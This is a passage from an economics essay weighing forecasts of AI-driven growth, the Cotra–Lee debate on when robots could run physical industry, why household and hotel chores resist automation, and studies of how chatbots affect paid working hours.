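Economic models cannot settle how large the gain would be. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a range of opinion from less than 2 percent of extra GDP over ten years to growth above 30 percent a year. Epoch AI built its own model, GATE, to connect these views, but intends it for qualitative insight, not precise forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GATE has more than forty parameters and can be unstable.

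The more radical possibility is that AI automates AI research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI company will probably reach the point in 2027 where it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

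Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even under their most aggressive model. That is a good reason to revise the forecast, but it also shows that their model was unreliable. METR's estimate is uncertain too, since METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3.

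This is a forecast of capability, the first of the four steps from a machine to hours saved. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that white-collar work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. The earlier table shows that automating a third of tasks multiplies output by 1.2 to 2.3, depending on σ and on whether workers move. That would be an enormous gain if it came within a few years, but it would happen only once. For growth to keep accelerating, the AI researchers would also have to speed up physical work by building better robots.

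Korinek and colleagues doubt that this would happen quickly. In their model, research itself depends on physical tasks such as running experiments, so faster AI research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They consider this estimate a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some ways in which research and automation speed each other up.

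For household robots, the timeline depends on which explanation of Moravec's paradox is right. A large number of AI researchers could fix inefficient learning in software, but if the obstacle is a lack of data or good hardware, someone would still have to record robots in real homes and build better hands.

### AI that needs no human hands

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine Asterisk about how soon machines could do all the physical work that matters to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls this milestone self-sufficient AI, meaning that AI systems and robots could run the mines, power plants and chip factories well enough to keep growing in number even if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate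 is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases much of his estimate on delivery robots. About six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where the company Starship used small wheeled robots to deliver lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he thinks they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, maintenance staff, and thin profit margins have slowed their spread. Similarly, Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

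Cotra and Lee disagree most about whether today's humanoid robots are held back more by their hardware or their AI. Cotra thinks AI is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars, and that better AI would make the existing robots useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

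If production doubles every year, an example that Cotra puts to Lee, total production would grow from the 15,000 humanoids that companies deployed in 2025 to 100 million in about 12 years. If production triples every year, it would take about eight years. Lee guesses that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. One hundred million is fewer than one for each American household, and factories would probably buy many of them. Even a breakthrough next year would therefore leave many homes without a capable robot until the late 2030s.

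Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person does the rest, for example by putting a box of parts next to a robot that is bolted to the floor. Washing machines have worked this way for decades. The arrangement is bad for self-sufficiency, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile to do the last 1 percent, but quite good for output, since one worker can serve many machines. A home has only one washing machine to load, so the same arrangement frees much less of a person's time.

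Cotra replies that companies will train robots on the most valuable physical tasks, such as those in chip factories, because automating them is profitable. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. She also considers a route that needs no humanoids, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny self-replicating machines with human help. Neither she nor Lee can say much about how likely that is. None of these routes depends on automating housework, so AI could become self-sufficient while people still did the chores themselves.

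Cotra and Lee broadly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years, including how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would also like someone to work out how many people today's AI systems depend on for chips and power. She guesses tens of millions.

### Is the home a fair comparison?

Homes differ from firms in four ways that could make them slower to automate. Most obviously, nobody pays a wage for housework. A firm that saves an hour of labour can cut its wage bill, but a family that buys a robot vacuum spends money and gets back time. Because of this difference, machines sometimes turned paid work into unpaid housework, as when families replaced paid laundresses with a home washing machine.

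Homes are also small and varied, which is why machines fold sheets for commercial laundries but not for families. A robot in an office or hotel can learn one layout and reuse it.

Competition should also speed up adoption by firms, but it doesn't always make it fast. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes a 40-year switch from steam to electric power in factories, which had both wage bills and rivals. American homes took just as long to adopt the washing machine. Factories had to be reorganised to get the full benefit of electricity, and homes had to be wired and plumbed, so weak incentives can't be the only reason appliances spread slowly.

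The fourth difference is that standards rise, and here the household record may mislead forecasters most. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, women kept spending about six hours a week on laundry but washed perhaps four times as much. The machines failed to free women's time, but each hour of work got through about 3.5 times as much laundry, a gain of more than 3 percent a year. That is faster than American income per person has grown since 1870, although the estimate relies on one farm wife's timed washdays. GDP did not record this gain because the work was unpaid.

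The Cowan paradox is thus evidence about hours, not output. Forecasters should not expect AI to fail to raise growth just because people keep working as long as before. Coyle makes the related point that most economic studies of AI estimate how much it will raise productivity, while few examine what people will want the extra output for. Clean sheets raised welfare because people wanted them, but extra paperwork would not have. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks that AI has so far added little to the things people care about every day, such as family, food and transport.

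### The same chores done for pay

We can separate weak incentives from technical difficulty by looking at businesses that do the same chores. Hotels, laundries and restaurants pay wages and compete for customers, so they have a reason to automate. If these businesses automated a chore long ago, households have been slow to do so because their incentives are weak, but if businesses still do the chore by hand, it is probably hard to automate.

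| Chore | What machines do in paid work | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Wash, dry, iron and fold sheets; robots have begun to fold towels and napkins | Sort, load and feed in the edges of sheets |
| Hotel rooms | Little beyond vacuuming | Make beds, clean bathrooms, tidy, restock |
| Washing up | Wash a rack of dishes within minutes | Scrape, load, stack, scrub pots |
| Cooking | Make bread and ready meals in factories; heat and time food in restaurants | Most preparation and cooking to order |

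Commercial laundries have automated more of the work than homes have, so the small scale of the home partly explains why home laundry has been slow to automate. The same is true of cooking, since factories can make bread and ready meals for thousands of homes at once.

Hotel rooms are a much better test, because a hotel pays its cleaners and has many nearly identical rooms. If a hotel has 70 occupied rooms a day and each takes a cleaner half an hour, a typical pace, the work takes about 12,800 hours a year and costs $256,000 at $20 an hour. A couple who spend 77 minutes a day on cleaning, laundry and washing up put in about 470 hours a year. The hotel therefore has 27 times as many hours to save, all of them paid, and a machine that did half the work would be worth about $128,000 a year. Yet people still make the beds and clean the bathrooms, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more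 than 800,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2023.

Low pay is part of the reason hotels still rely on people to clean rooms. If cleaners earn $20 an hour, a hotel would reject most of the robots in the earlier cost table and accept only the one that worked at half a person's speed and ran without help 92 percent of the time. But no robot on sale can clean a room at that speed, whatever the wage. Soft bed linen, wet bathrooms and guests' scattered belongings make the work hard for robots, as similar conditions do in homes.

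Dishwashing machines let each restaurant worker clean more plates, as Lee's account of specialised robots would predict, but they didn't replace the workers. Josephine Cochrane sold the machines to restaurants in the nineteenth century, and more than a century later American employers still had over 400,000 people with the job title of dishwasher.

Weak incentives therefore explain some of the gap in automation between homes and laundries, but much less of the general lack of automation in cleaning and cooking. This makes the household record a fairly good guide to paid work that involves handling varied objects, including much hospital and construction work. It is a poor guide to office work, where the dexterity problem doesn't arise. Household paperwork is the housework most like office work, but its record is short. Chatbots spread within a few years, and nobody has yet shown that they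 save families many hours.

### AI and paid working hours

Paid work may have its own version of the Cowan paradox. When AI cuts the time a task takes by a share x, total hours stay the same if output rises by a share x/(1 − x). A 3.1 percent rise in output offsets a 3 percent saving, and a doubling offsets a 50 percent saving.

So far, chatbots have saved workers little time and barely changed their hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, and linked their answers to official records, for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour a week. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed in any occupation, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

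An experiment gives a slightly more hopeful result. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) followed more than 7,000 office workers in 66 firms, some of whom were randomly assigned an AI assistant. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the six-month study and worked less outside normal hours. The study found no sign that they did more tasks or different ones. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a survey, but the study covers only people who were given a tool while most of their firm's routines stayed the same.

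*AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), by Wei Jiang and colleagues, points the other way. It uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, the same kind of data that researchers use for housework, and finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI began working longer and had less leisure. The likely reason is that AI makes an hour of their work more valuable, so they or their employers want more of it. However, these are mostly office jobs, and many people began working from home after 2020. The diaries can't fully separate the effect of that shift from the effect of AI.

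All three studies predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about later systems. If AI replaces whole jobs, average hours could fall sharply while people who keep their jobs work as long as before. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030.

People would spend some of those lost working hours on household work. *Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis, 2013) found that when Americans' paid hours fell, they put about 30 percent of the lost time into home production and about half into leisure. At that rate, a person who lost a 40-hour job to AI would do about 12 more hours of household work a week, more than an average man and woman together now spend on cleaning, laundry and washing up.
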